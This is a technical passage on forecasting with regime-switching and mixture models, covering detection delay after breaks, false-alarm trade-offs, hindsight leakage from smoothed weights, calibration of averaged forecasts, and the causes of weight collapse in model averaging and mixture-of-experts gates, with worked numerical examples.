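At the end of the run of zeros, the predicted weight on B is 0.023. When the first 2 arrives, B's density there is e² (7.4) times A's, so the odds on B rise from 0.024 to 0.174, a filtered weight of 0.148. The predict step turns this into 0.98 × 0.148 + 0.02 × 0.852, or 0.16, for the next forecast. The table covers the forecasts of the first four values after the break. Its last two columns give the forecast's expected squared error and the coverage of its 90% interval when the outcome comes from B.

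| Value forecast | Weight on B | Mean | Stated variance | 90% interval | Expected squared error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.09 | −1.63 to 1.78 | 4.82 | 41% |
| Second | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1.54 | −1.56 to 2.58 | 3.81 | 72% |
| Third | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.97 | −1.18 to 3.37 | 1.69 | 91% |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 1.79 | 1.37 | −0.29 to 3.59 | 1.04 | 93% |

The first forecast misses because 2 lies above its interval. The model is still correct in this example, and its interval covers 90% of outcomes on average, as it should. Coverage is 91.1% if A continues, which has probability 0.977, and 41% if the series has just moved to B, which has probability 0.023. Without warning of the break, even a forecaster with the correct model and parameters will miss more often than not in the first period after it.

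The forecast's spread also responds late. The first forecast's expected squared error is more than four times its stated variance, and the second's is about two and a half times. The stated variance is largest at the third value, when the weights are closest to even, but by then the expected squared error has fallen below it. Someone using this variance as a warning would get the clearest signal two periods after the break.

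The third forecast's mean, 1.17, is too high for regime A and too low for regime B, but outcomes near it are still common because the mixture has one broad hump with its top near 1.7. Two normal components with the same standard deviation can produce separate peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and in this example they are exactly two apart. With equal weights and means four standard deviations apart, there are two peaks and the mean falls in the gap between them. Only 6% of outcomes then fall within half a component standard deviation of the mean, compared with 18% for a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance. A forecaster who reports only the mean and variance here misleads readers about which outcomes are likely.

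### How long the weights take to move

The filter is easier to analyse in log odds. Let L_n be the logarithm of the odds on B after observation x_n, and let h be the probability of a switch at each step, 0.02 in the example. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018), a review of how observers track a changing signal, writes the update as the sum of the current evidence and a discounted prior belief:

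L_n = log [f_B(x_n) / f_A(x_n)] + log [((1 − h)e^{L_{n−1}} + h) / (h e^{L_{n−1}} + 1 − h)]

In the example, the evidence term is 2x_n − 2, which averages −2 in regime A and +2 in regime B. In general, for two normal regimes with the same variance σ² and means that differ by Δ, each observation adds evidence averaging Δ²/(2σ²) for the regime that holds. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are.

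The discounting keeps a long spell in one regime from making the next break ever harder to detect. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, show that the prior log odds can never exceed log[(1 − h)/h] in absolute value. With h at 0.02, the limit is log 49, or 3.9. If the forecaster ruled out switching, 200 observations from A would push the log odds on B to about −400, and another 200 from B would be needed to cancel them. With h at 0.02, the log odds on B are about −3.75 before each new observation, whether the spell in A has lasted 20 periods or 200.

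The approximate delay before the weights favour the new regime follows directly:

delay ≈ log prior odds against the new regime / average evidence per observation

In the example, the delay is 3.75/2, or about 1.9 observations, and the filtered weight on B does pass one half after the second observation. Adding log[q/(1 − q)] to the numerator gives the delay before the weight reaches a higher level q. For q = 0.9, the formula gives 3.0 observations, and the filtered weight after the third is 0.91.

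The delay is much longer when the regimes are closer together. In the table, h stays at 0.02 and the distance between the means varies. The last column gives the number of observations it takes for the weight on B to pass one half in the filter itself, again with every value at its regime's mean.

| Distance between means (standard deviations) | Weight on B before the break | Average evidence per observation | Delay by the formula | Delay in the filter |
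|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.020 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.125 | 14.2 | 11 |

When the regimes are hard to tell apart, the filter never gives either one a very high probability, so the weights have less far to move when a break comes. The formula also leaves out the discounting during the delay, which pulls the odds towards even, so the filter's delay is shorter than the last figure. Still, 11 observations is more than a fifth of the average regime, which lasts 50.

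The delay matters relative to the length of the regimes. *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching* (2026) measures this with κ = s̄σ²/Δ², where s̄ is the probability of a switch at a given step and σ²/Δ² sets the number of observations needed to separate the means. In the table, κ rises from 0.005 when the means are two standard deviations apart to 0.08 when they are half a standard deviation apart. A larger κ means the weights have less time to settle before the next switch.

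### The price of faster detection

Real observations are noisy, so the delay varies. From log odds of −3.75, a single value above 2.87 pushes the weight on B past one half. Regime B produces such a value 19% of the time, in which case the filter detects the break at once. Regime A also produces one about once in 490 observations, which causes a false alarm.

A forecaster can shorten the delay by assuming that breaks are more common. If h is 0.1 instead of 0.02, the log odds on B settle at about −2.05, and a single value above 2.03 is enough to signal a break. The chance of detecting a break at the first observation rises from 19% to 49%. But regime A produces a value that high about once in 47 observations, so false alarms are roughly ten times as frequent. Glaze and colleagues find the same trade-off in general, and it is most severe when each observation carries little evidence.

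Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, review the theory of this trade-off. In the basic problem a series breaks once, permanently, and both distributions are known. The filter is then Chib's one-way chain with two regimes, and the analyst raises an alarm when the filtered probability that the break has happened passes a threshold. If the chance of a break is the same in every period, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm. Their simulations used a shift of one standard deviation in the mean and a 1% chance of a break in each period:

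| Threshold for the alarm | Probability that the alarm comes before the break | Average delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.2% | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.056% | 18.6 |

For small false-alarm probabilities α, the average detection delay is approximately |log α| / (D + |log(1 − ρ)|), where D is the average evidence per observation and ρ is the chance of a break in each period. In one example, each tenfold cut in α adds about 4.5 observations to the delay. Small shifts take far longer to detect. In another example, the mean moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the probability that a break had occurred took about 500 observations to reach 0.8.

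These results assume a known probability for the date of the break, but detection is still delayed without that assumption. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves a lower limit on any detector's delay over a long period of T observations. The limit grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm, and with the logarithm of T, since a longer period gives more opportunities for a false alarm.

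A claim that one model detects breaks sooner than another is therefore of little use unless both raise false alarms at the same rate. *Scale or speed?* (2026), a study of volatility-regime forecasts, compares models on this basis. It smooths each model's regime probabilities and declares a switch only when a new regime's probability exceeds a threshold and remains the highest for several observations. It chooses the settings on one set of simulated paths, subject to a limit on false alarms, and applies them once to another set.

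A mixture forecast doesn't require a decision about whether a break has occurred, so its performance worsens less abruptly. After an unusually high value in regime A, the next forecast moves towards B and becomes wider than necessary. Later forecasts move back as ordinary values arrive. Sensitive weights therefore make forecasts less sharp during the long stretches when nothing has changed.

### How quickly knowledge of the regime loses its value

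By Krolzig's formula, information about the current regime in the two-regime example is multiplied by 0.96 with each step ahead, so half is gone after about 17 steps. If regime B is certain to hold today, its forecast weight is 0.98 one step ahead, 0.75 at 17 steps and 0.56 at 50. The mean of the forecast falls from 1.96 to 1.5 and then 1.13, close to the long-run average of 1, and the variance between the components rises from 0.08 to 0.75 and then 0.98. Slow detection therefore does most harm at short horizons, while forecasts far ahead are wide whatever the current weights are.

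In the example, a delay of two observations is short compared with a half-life of 17. For US economic growth, the delay and the half-life are about equal. *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index* describes a two-regime model of quarterly growth in gross domestic product (GDP) that Hamilton has run in public since 2005. Its current parameters are annualised growth of 3.88% in expansions and −1.52% in recessions, with a variance of 10.18 in both. An expansion continues into the next quarter with probability 0.944 and a recession with probability 0.696.

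The regime means are 1.7 standard deviations apart, so one quarter's data shifts the log odds by 1.43 on average. After a long expansion, the log odds against recession are about 2.6, so the expected delay before the recession weight passes one half is 1.8 quarters. The average recession lasts 3.3 quarters, so a typical one is more than half over by then. Information about the regime has a half-life of 1.6 quarters, so the recession's last quarters are of little use for forecasting growth a year ahead.

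Hamilton's actual announcements took longer. He declares a recession when the index passes 67%, and he needs the next quarter's GDP figure to calculate the index for any quarter. He announced the recession that began in the fourth quarter of 2007 on 30 January 2009, and the one that began in the first quarter of 2020 on 30 July 2020. His calls, including those he reconstructed for earlier decades from the figures published at the time, came about four to fourteen months after the end of the recession's first quarter. They took this long partly because many recession quarters look like weak expansions. In the post-war data he examined, output grew in 19 of 45 recession quarters.

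### Filtered and smoothed weights

The extra quarter of data improves the index because later observations help identify earlier regimes. A smoothed weight uses the whole sample to estimate the regime at each date. The table compares the weights on B in the two-regime example, assuming the run of twos continues for a long time.

| Value | Predicted, before the value arrives | Filtered, once it has arrived | With one later value | Smoothed |
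|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last from A | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| First from B | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Second from B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Third from B | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The weights used in the forecasts did not pass one half until the third value. The smoothed weights jump from 0.12 to 0.88 exactly at the break, so a chart of them makes detection of the new regime look immediate. Rebuilding the first forecast with the smoothed weight of 0.88 would give a 90% interval from −0.37 to 3.58. That interval contains the observed value of 2, which fell outside the real forecast's interval, so a calibration test based on smoothed weights would hide the most important failure.

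Later data help date a break, but they are not available when the forecast is made. Chauvet and Hamilton (2005), in *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points*, found that waiting for one more quarter of GDP growth before calling a turning point reduces the risk of misclassification. The table shows why, as a single later value raises the weight for B's first observation from 0.15 to 0.53.

Hindsight can also enter a forecast that uses only filtered weights. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026), an audit of models that forecast stock returns, points out that a filter leaks future information if the analyst estimated its parameters, or the scaling of its inputs, on the full evaluation period. Those estimates then reflect where regime B lies before the series has ever entered it. The audit therefore fits both using only data from before each evaluation block.

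Data revisions are another source of leakage. The St. Louis Federal Reserve's database includes both Hamilton's index and a recession measure that Marcelle Chauvet developed from four monthly indicators. According to Econbrowser, the website where Hamilton reports his index, each value of the index uses only the GDP figures available one quarter later and never changes afterwards. Chauvet's series uses all of today's data, including revisions, to infer the regime at every past date. Only Hamilton's index shows what someone could have known at the time, although the two charts look similar.

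### When averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

A regime mixture is a weighted average of distributions. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that if several different forecasts are each calibrated, any average of them with fixed positive weights is too wide.

A forecast's PIT value is its cumulative probability at the outcome, so the PIT value of an averaged forecast is the weighted average of the individual PIT values. Each calibrated forecaster's PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, with variance 1/12. Because the forecasts differ, their PIT values are not perfectly correlated, so their average has a smaller variance. The averaged PIT values therefore cluster around the middle, which means the averaged forecast distributions are too wide.

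For example, suppose the outcome is the sum of three independent standard normal quantities. One forecaster sees the first and another sees the second. Each issues a normal forecast with variance 2, centred on the quantity they have seen, and both are calibrated. An equal-weight average of the two distributions gives 90% intervals that cover about 96% of outcomes. A better forecast would be centred on the sum of the two observed quantities, with variance 1, but averaging the two distributions can't produce it.

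The theorem does not apply to regime mixtures, because it assumes that each component is a calibrated forecast of the series. Regime A's component is calibrated only while A holds. If a forecaster issued it in every period, its PIT values would pile up near 1 whenever the series was in B.

Gneiting and Ranjan also prove that a forecast is calibrated if it equals the true distribution of the outcome given some body of information. A mixture with correct components and correct regime probabilities is the true distribution given the data so far, so it is calibrated. The weights don't have to vary, which is why the forecaster with a fixed weight of 0.2 on turbulence was calibrated overall. If the parameters are estimated or the mixture omits a regime, the probabilities are no longer correct and calibration is no longer guaranteed.

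The theorem does apply when a forecaster averages complete forecasting systems. If a Markov-switching model and a change-point model are both calibrated but give different forecasts, averaging them with fixed weights of one half produces a forecast distribution that is too wide. The extra width often helps in practice because real models' forecasts tend to be too narrow, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this partly explains why averaging has been so successful.

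The beta-transformed pool is meant to correct the excess width of averaged forecasts. It passes the averaged cumulative probability through a beta distribution function, whose two parameters can narrow or widen the result. When both parameters equal 1, the transformation changes nothing. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) uses the method with two sources of forecasts and estimates the parameters and the weight from training data. After a break, a correction learned from earlier data may no longer fit. If the combined models have become too narrow in the new regime, a transformation that narrows the average further will make coverage worse.

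## Why one component can take all the weight

Fixed weights of one half keep both systems in the forecast, but weights estimated from data can give almost everything to one component. This does no harm if that component is right. In a collapse, however, one component holds nearly all the weight regardless of which components are needed to fit the data. Collapse can result from Bayesian updating, a shift to a regime outside the model, maximum-likelihood estimation or the way a gate learns. The remedies differ by cause, and all have drawbacks.

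### Updating among models that are all false

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability, the probability that it is the true one given the data. If the models start with equal probabilities, the log odds between two of them equal the difference in their total log scores:

log(w_1/w_2) = Σ_t [log p_1(y_t) − log p_2(y_t)]

Here p_k(y_t) is the density that model k assigned to observation t before it arrived. The differences add up, so a small advantage soon becomes decisive. If one model's log score is better by 0.05 per observation, the odds in its favour are about 150 to 1 after 100 observations and 22,000 to 1 after 200. A correct normal forecast has an advantage of this size over one whose mean is wrong by a third of a standard deviation.

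The calculation is the same when both models are false. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), Yao, Vehtari and colleagues consider Bayesian averaging appropriate when the true model is among the candidates. Otherwise, the weight eventually goes to the single model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if that model is poor. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) warns that this can lead to overconfidence.

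The method also assumes that one model generated the whole sample. If the advantage of 0.05 reverses after 200 observations, the weights take another 200 to become equal again. Hamilton's filter avoids this delay because its switching probability limits the log odds, but an average over whole models, such as Pesaran and colleagues' average over different numbers of breaks, has no such limit.

*A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) presents the posterior weights as the solution to a minimisation problem, which helps to explain the concentration. The weights minimise

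Σ_k w_k log(w_k/w_k⁰) − Σ_t Σ_k w_k log p_k(y_t)

where w_k⁰ is the prior weight. The first sum penalises departures from the prior weights, but with K equally likely models it can never exceed log K. The second sum rewards each model for its own accuracy and grows with the sample. It is also linear in the weights, so on its own it is best satisfied by putting everything on the model with the highest total.

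### Pools and stacking

Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, choose weights that maximise the log score of the combined forecast:

Σ_t log Σ_k w_k p_k(y_t)

A model can now receive weight for doing well when the others do badly. The table adapts one of their examples, with two periods and three models.

| Forecast | Density in period 1 | Density in period 2 | Total log score |
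|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.83 |
| Early model | 1.0 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Late model | 0.1 | 1.0 | −2.30 |
| Equal pool of early and late | 0.55 | 0.55 | −1.20 |

If this pattern repeated ten times, Bayesian averaging would give the steady model 98% of the weight. The optimal pool gives the steady model no weight, although that model has the best score of the three models.

Geweke and Amisano also pooled six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index over 7,324 days from 1976 to 2005. The best single model was t-GARCH, which describes changing volatility with fat-tailed shocks. Its log score was −9,317.50, which put it 19 points, or 0.0026 per day, ahead of the runner-up, a Markov mixture. In a Bayesian comparison, even that gap implies odds of about 200 million to one in favor of t-GARCH. Yet the optimal pool gave t-GARCH a weight of only 0.417, with 0.319 on EGARCH,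 another volatility model, and 0.264 on the Markov mixture. The pool's score was −9,264.83, which was 53 points better than t-GARCH alone.

Computing those weights required the whole sample, so no forecaster could have used them at the time. Weights recomputed each day from past data scored −9,267.82, only three points worse. Equal weights on the three chosen models scored −9,265.62, so the exact weights mattered much less than keeping all three models.

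Stacking, the method of Yao and colleagues, uses the same objective but replaces p_k(y_t) with the density of y_t from a fit that leaves y_t out. Doing this exactly means refitting every model once per observation, so they approximate it by reweighting simulation draws from a single fit. If the series has a break, the density for the first value after it comes from a model fitted to the rest of the new regime, so it uses later data, as smoothed weights do. The one-step-ahead densities in Geweke and Amisano's pools avoid this problem.

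The drawback of either method is that the weights reflect how useful each model was over the whole past. After thousands of observations, the first twenty from a new regime barely change them.

### Forgetting and fixed share

Dynamic model averaging gives older evidence less weight. In *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010) raise each weight to a power α slightly below 1 before every update, add a small constant c and rescale. Without the constant, the log odds become a discounted sum, in which evidence from n observations ago counts α^n times as much as the newest evidence. A steady advantage of 0.05 per observation then moves the log odds towards a limit of 0.05/(1 − α).

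| Forgetting factor α | Long-run weight on the better model | Observations to return to even if the advantage reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | Approaches 1 | As many as came before |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 | 14 |

Raftery and colleagues used 0.99 throughout, which still lets a model with this small advantage take nearly all the weight. Unlike in ordinary averaging, however, other models can regain weight within a reasonable time.

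Forgetting also discards evidence that remains valid. In one simulation, the same model generated all 19,058 observations, but it had the highest weight among 17 candidates only 73% of the time. Its main competitors were larger models that contained it. The method also discounted old data when estimating coefficients, and its 95% intervals for one coefficient contained the true value 99.6% of the time. In the same study's real application, predicting the thickness of metal strip leaving a rolling mill, this caution did not reduce accuracy. Averaging 17 models gave a mean squared error of 68.9 in the unstable early period, against 77.5 for the best of three established models, and the two errors were almost equal later.

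Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed the fixed-share rule, which redistributes part of the weight at every step. IISc's *Lecture 10 Scribe Notes* (2015), from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, give the formula. With a sharing rate s and N models, it is

w_{i,t+1} = (1 − s)v_{i,t} + (s/N) Σ_j v_{j,t}

where v_{i,t} is the old weight multiplied by exp(−η × loss), and η sets how strongly losses count. If the loss is the negative log score and η is 1, v_{i,t} is the old weight times the density, as in Bayes' rule. Fixed share is then Hamilton's filter with the same probability of switching to any other model.

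With two models, a sharing rate of 0.04 corresponds to a 2% chance of switching. An advantage of 0.05 per observation then gives a weight of 0.74, and the weights become equal again 15 observations after the advantage reverses, much as with a forgetting factor of 0.95. The rules differ more when the evidence is strong. With an advantage of 2 per observation, the log odds reach 40 under forgetting at 0.95 without the constant c, and they still take 14 observations to change sign after the advantage reverses. Under fixed share, the prior log odds cannot exceed 3.9, so the change takes only two observations. The constant c in dynamic model averaging gives similar protection by keeping every weight above zero.

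How much log score fixed share loses depends on how often the best model changes. If one model is best throughout, ordinary Bayesian averaging is hard to beat for finding it. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note that with N models, classical algorithms of this type lose at most log N in total log score against the best single model, however long the series. For six models, that limit is 1.8 points. With two models and a sharing rate of 0.04, fixed share can lose a further 0.02 points in every period without a switch, or about 4 points over 200 observations. Each switch it follows can add as much as 3.9 points to the loss.

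In *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, Bousquet shows how to tune the sharing rate automatically. This adds the same loss as learning a coin's bias from its tosses, but the memory required grows with the number of models times the number of periods.

### A shift to a regime outside the model

Keeping some weight on every component helps only if one of them fits. In the earlier example, regimes A and B have means of 0 and 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a 2% chance of switching at each step. Suppose that after a long spell in A, the series moves to a new regime with a mean of 6, and the first value is 6.

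Before this value arrives, the log odds on B are −3.75. The value adds 2 × 6 − 2 = 10, which raises the log odds to 6.25 and the filtered weight on B to about 0.998. The next forecast has a 90% interval from 0.22 to 3.63, and the forecast probability of a value of 6 or more is about 3 in 100,000. If the series stays near 6, B keeps about 98% of the weight in every later forecast, and the forecasts do not improve.

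The forecast is also narrower than it would be after an ordinary break. The first observation of 2 from regime B raised the stated variance to 1.54. A value of 6 is so much more likely under B than under A that the mixture puts almost all its weight on B, and the stated variance is only 1.09. The expected squared error in the new regime is about 17.

This happens because the weights only compare the components with one another. B gave the value 6 a density of 0.00013 and A gave it 0.000000006. The filter uses only their ratio, about 22,000, and would give the same weights if both densities were a thousand times higher. The forecast made beforehand shows how unexpected the value was, since it gave a value of 6 or more a probability below one in a million. Anyone monitoring PIT values or log scores would see the problem at once.

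Changing the weights doesn't help either, because no mixture of A and B puts appreciable probability near 6. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) makes the general point that a weighted average of forecast distributions cannot reproduce a true distribution that isn't itself such an average.

One remedy is to add a broad component for regimes the model does not describe. Suppose this component is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and it has 1% of each forecast's weight in ordinary times. When the 6 arrives, its weight jumps to 0.99. If the broad regime has a 98% chance of continuing, the next forecast gives a value of 6 or more a probability of about 27%. In ordinary times, the added component worsens the log score by about 0.01 per observation and makes the 90% intervals about 2% wider.

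The protection is crude because the 90% interval after the shift is about ±16. It also works only for distant regimes. If the new mean were 3.5, B would have an average log score of −2.54 and the broad component −3.29. The filter would therefore keep its weight on B, although B's 90% intervals would cover little more than half of the outcomes.

Making the component wider raises its density far from its centre but lowers it nearby. Increasing its standard deviation to 100 cuts its density at 6 to about an eighth. Yao and colleagues describe a similar sensitivity in Bayesian averaging. If a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, changing the scale of its prior from 10 to 100 leaves the prior essentially flat over that range but divides the model's posterior probability by about ten.

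A component that learns from the new data is more useful than one that stays broad. Adams and MacKay's run-length method supplies a component that learns this way after each break, but it discards what it learned about earlier regimes, which might return.

### A component that shrinks onto one observation

Pools combine already fitted models, whereas most regime mixtures estimate the components and weights together. Joint estimation can give better forecasts. Geweke and Amisano illustrate this with a series whose mean is 1 after a positive value and −1 after a negative one, with variance 1 in both cases. They fit two normal models separately, one with a mean of at least 1 and the other with a mean of at most −1.

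| Forecast | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Either model alone | −1.974 |
| Optimal pool, with equal weights | −1.866 |
| Mixture with jointly estimated components | −1.756 |
| True model, which uses the sign of the last value | −1.419 |

A model fitted alone has to cover both regimes, so it needs a variance of 3. In the joint mixture, each component describes one regime and has the correct variance of 1. Most of the remaining gap arises because the weights are constant and don't depend on the last value, which carries information about the regime.

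Joint estimation by maximum likelihood has pitfalls, which Geweke and Amisano credit Quandt with recognising in 1974. If the components are normal and each has its own variance, the likelihood has no maximum. When one component is centred exactly on an observation and its standard deviation σ shrinks towards zero, its density there, 1/(σ√(2π)), grows without limit. The other component still gives the remaining observations positive density, so the likelihood of the whole sample also grows without limit.

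Suppose a standard normal component fits 100 observations well, and a second component with a weight of 0.01 is added, centered on an observation at 0. The other 99 observations lose about 1 point of log likelihood in total because the first component's weight falls to 0.99. If the second component's standard deviation, σ, is 0.001, the observation at 0 gains 2.4 points, so the fit appears to improve by 1.4. If σ is one millionth, the net improvement is 8.2, and each further tenfold cut in σ adds another 2.3.

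The shrunken component describes one past date, and the other holds 99% of the weight. If the data contain the calm and turbulent periods of the first example, that component has to describe both. Its variance is then about 2.6 and its 90% interval is about ±2.65, which covers 99% of calm outcomes and 62% of turbulent ones.

The simplest remedy is to give all components the same variance, as Jacobs and colleagues did by fixing it at 1, but then calm and turbulent regimes cannot differ in variance. Setting a minimum variance instead lets them differ, though the analyst has to choose the minimum and may rule out a truly quiet regime.

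A prior on the variance is less abrupt. Pesaran and colleagues' gamma distribution for 1/σ² multiplies the likelihood by a term of the form exp(−d/σ²), with d positive. As σ shrinks, this term falls much faster than 1/σ rises, so narrowing a component to a spike no longer makes the product grow without limit. The prior has the most influence on regimes with few observations, including any that has just begun.

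### A component that stops learning

In a learned gate, a component can lose its weight before it has learned enough to be useful. Suppose two experts in Jacobs and colleagues' system are equally accurate, but the gate starts with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The second expert gets 1% of the credit for each case, so it learns about a hundredth as fast as the first and falls further behind. It gets half the credit for a case only if its squared error is 9.2 lower than the first expert's.

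The gate is slow to correct this because the training signal for an expert's score is its share of the credit minus its current weight. If an expert has a weight near zero and receives almost no credit, this difference is also near zero. Sparse gates make the problem worse, since an expert outside the top k receives no credit for the case. Sun and colleagues note that dense gates keep gradients, the signals that adjust the parameters, flowing to every expert, but require running every expert on every input. Even with a dense gate, the signal to a neglected expert can be very small.

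Quiblier, Friedman and Ricci (2025), in *MODE*, use a load-balancing penalty against this kind of collapse. MODE is a mixture of experts for systems that switch between laws of motion, such as cells that either keep dividing or leave the cycle to specialise. Let π_{i,s} be the gate's weight on expert s for case i, and π̄_s its average over a batch of B training cases. With K experts, the penalty is

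Σ_s π̄_s [log π̄_s − log(1/K)]

This is zero when the experts have equal average weights and log K when one expert has everything. With two experts, average weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.37, and complete collapse gives 0.69. Quiblier and colleagues found that their gate also tended towards the opposite failure, with equal weights for every case. They therefore added a second penalty on indecision, the average entropy of the weights:

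−(1/B) Σ_i Σ_s π_{i,s} log π_{i,s}

The effect of the balancing term depends on its multiplier, which ranges from 0.0005 by default to 1 in two of the experiments. If a gate gives one of two experts a weight of 0.01 on every case, a multiplier of 1 pushes that expert's score up by 0.045. The prediction error can push the score down by at most 0.01, so the expert recovers. With the default multiplier, the upward push is about 0.00002, which is too small to make much difference.

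A strong penalty can distort the weights if the real regimes are not equally common. In the calm and turbulent example, the correct average weights of 0.8 and 0.2 incur a penalty of 0.19, which is more than the 0.15 in average log score that the forecaster gained by always knowing the regime. If one of two regimes makes up only 5% of cases, perfect balance requires its expert to take half of all the weight, so at least nine tenths of that expert's training weight comes from the common regime.

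The balancing penalty can also help create false regimes. If the data have only one regime, two identical experts with equal weights satisfy this penalty and forecast as well as one expert, but the entropy penalty is lower when the gate assigns each case firmly to one expert. Together, the penalties favour dividing the cases into two equal groups, even arbitrarily. The forecasts may suffer little beyond the loss from training each expert on half the data, but anyone who reads the weights as regime probabilities will infer switches that did not occur.

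The experiments in *MODE* do not show how often this occurs, because Quiblier and colleagues supplied the correct number of experts every time and did not compare results with and without the penalties. One result bears on calibration. In a simulated cell cycle, cells in a small region left the cycle with probability 0.15 per time step, but the gate learned 0.11. Both multipliers were 1. If the experts were perfectly distinguishable and only the entropy penalty applied, the best learned value for a true 0.15 would be about 0.04. The penalty therefore biases the estimate in the observed direction, but ordinary estimation error could also explain the gap. In general, when such penalties are added to a log score, the true probabilities no longer give the best expected result.

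Balancing doesn't guarantee success either. On real data from human cells, nine of ten random starts clearly separated cycling from exiting cells, and one did not. Each expert also has its own noise variance, and the objective penalises only the size of the coefficients, so it does not by itself prevent an expert from narrowing to fit just a few observations.

Another remedy is to train the experts on separate regimes first. Rajabi and Salehi (2026), in *A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification*, used a simulated series with regular regime switches to compare a learned gate with a rule that changes the weights only after errors rise. When all experts learned from all regimes, they tended to become generalists, and the gate's squared error just after switches was only 21% lower than the rule's. When each expert learned one regime and then stayed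 fixed, the rule's error was about 2.5 times the gate's. This approach needs labelled regimes in the training data, so it can prepare a model only for regimes that recur.

### Telling collapse from pruning

A component with almost no weight may be unnecessary. A stick-breaking gate, in which each component in turn takes a share of the remaining weight, can leave surplus components nearly empty by design. But the size of a weight does not show whether its component is needed. In Geweke and Amisano's pool, the Markov mixture had the smallest weight of the three models, yet removing it and choosing new weights lowered the log score by 31.3 points, compared with 15.5 for removing t-GARCH, which had the largest weight. The same check works for any mixture if the analyst scores it on data not used for fitting.

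Giving weight to a component that has none would not improve the log score if the ratio of its density to the combined forecast's density, averaged over all the outcomes, is at most 1. In the example with two periods, the steady model's ratio is 0.4/0.55, or 0.73, so it should stay excluded. Whether a component is excluded can depend on which others are in the pool. After Geweke and Amisano removed EGARCH, a simpler volatility model that had been excluded received a weight of 0.06.

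Both checks average over the whole sample, so the periods after breaks count for little. Rajabi and Salehi therefore report the error separately for a short window after each switch. The same windows work for log scores and coverage. If removing a component makes no difference overall but worsens forecasts after switches, the component was needed.

Retraining from different starting points helps identify a gate that stopped learning too early. If the runs that keep a component in use score better on new data, its disappearance in the other runs was a collapse. In a jointly estimated mixture, a tiny variance and weights that sum to about one over the sample indicate that a component has shrunk onto a single value.

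A broad component for unseen regimes will usually fail these checks until the series enters one. Over 200 typical observations from regime A, the average ratio of the broad component's density to A's is about 0.2, so removing it would improve the fit to past data. The forecaster has to set its weight by judging how often the series might enter a regime with no precedent.

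## Simulations in which the true regimes are known

Scoring forecasts separately after each switch requires knowing when the switches happened, which nobody knows for certain with real data. In a simulation, the analyst generates the series and so knows the regime at every date. The analyst can also give the forecaster the correct type of model and measure how much error remains.

### How much the correct model gains

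Bessec and Bouabdallah generated series from two-regime Markov-switching models with means or intercepts of +1 and −1 and an autoregressive coefficient of 0.2. The first regime continued with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.70 or 0.85, so visits to the second lasted 3.3 or 6.7 periods on average. In some versions the variance switched too. For each design they drew 2,000 series of 200 observations and forecast up to eight steps ahead from about 40 dates at the end of each series, re-estimating the models every time. They compared the switching models' forecasts with those from a linear autoregression, which has one set of parameters throughout.

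The table gives the switching model's mean absolute error divided by the linear model's. Each range covers six designs.

| Steps ahead | Second regime continues with probability 0.70 | Second regime continues with probability 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.88–0.91 |
| 2 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.92–0.93 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.96–0.98 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |

Even with the right type of model, the gain never exceeded 12%, and it had almost disappeared by eight steps ahead. It never exceeded 7% when measured by root mean squared error. Forecasting two related series together gave slightly smaller gains.

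Gains of this size are also hard to detect. In one-step-ahead forecasts, the switching model was significantly better in only 31% of trials on average under a standard test of equal accuracy, and in 61% under a more powerful test. A switching model could therefore be the right model even if it only ties with a linear one over 40 real forecasts.

### Where the error comes from

To measure how much each of Krolzig's sources of uncertainty adds to the error, Bessec and Bouabdallah compared forecasters who know progressively less, from one who knows every regime and parameter to one who has to estimate them all.

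| Source of error | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shock | The largest part one step ahead |
| Future regimes | 40–65% at longer horizons |
| Current regime | Almost nothing |
| Estimated parameters | 10–15% |

Forecasters can do little to reduce the error from unknown future regimes, because the next switch is random. Bessec and Bouabdallah conclude that better forecasts require better prediction of the regimes, but in their design, predicting them better would need information from outside the series.

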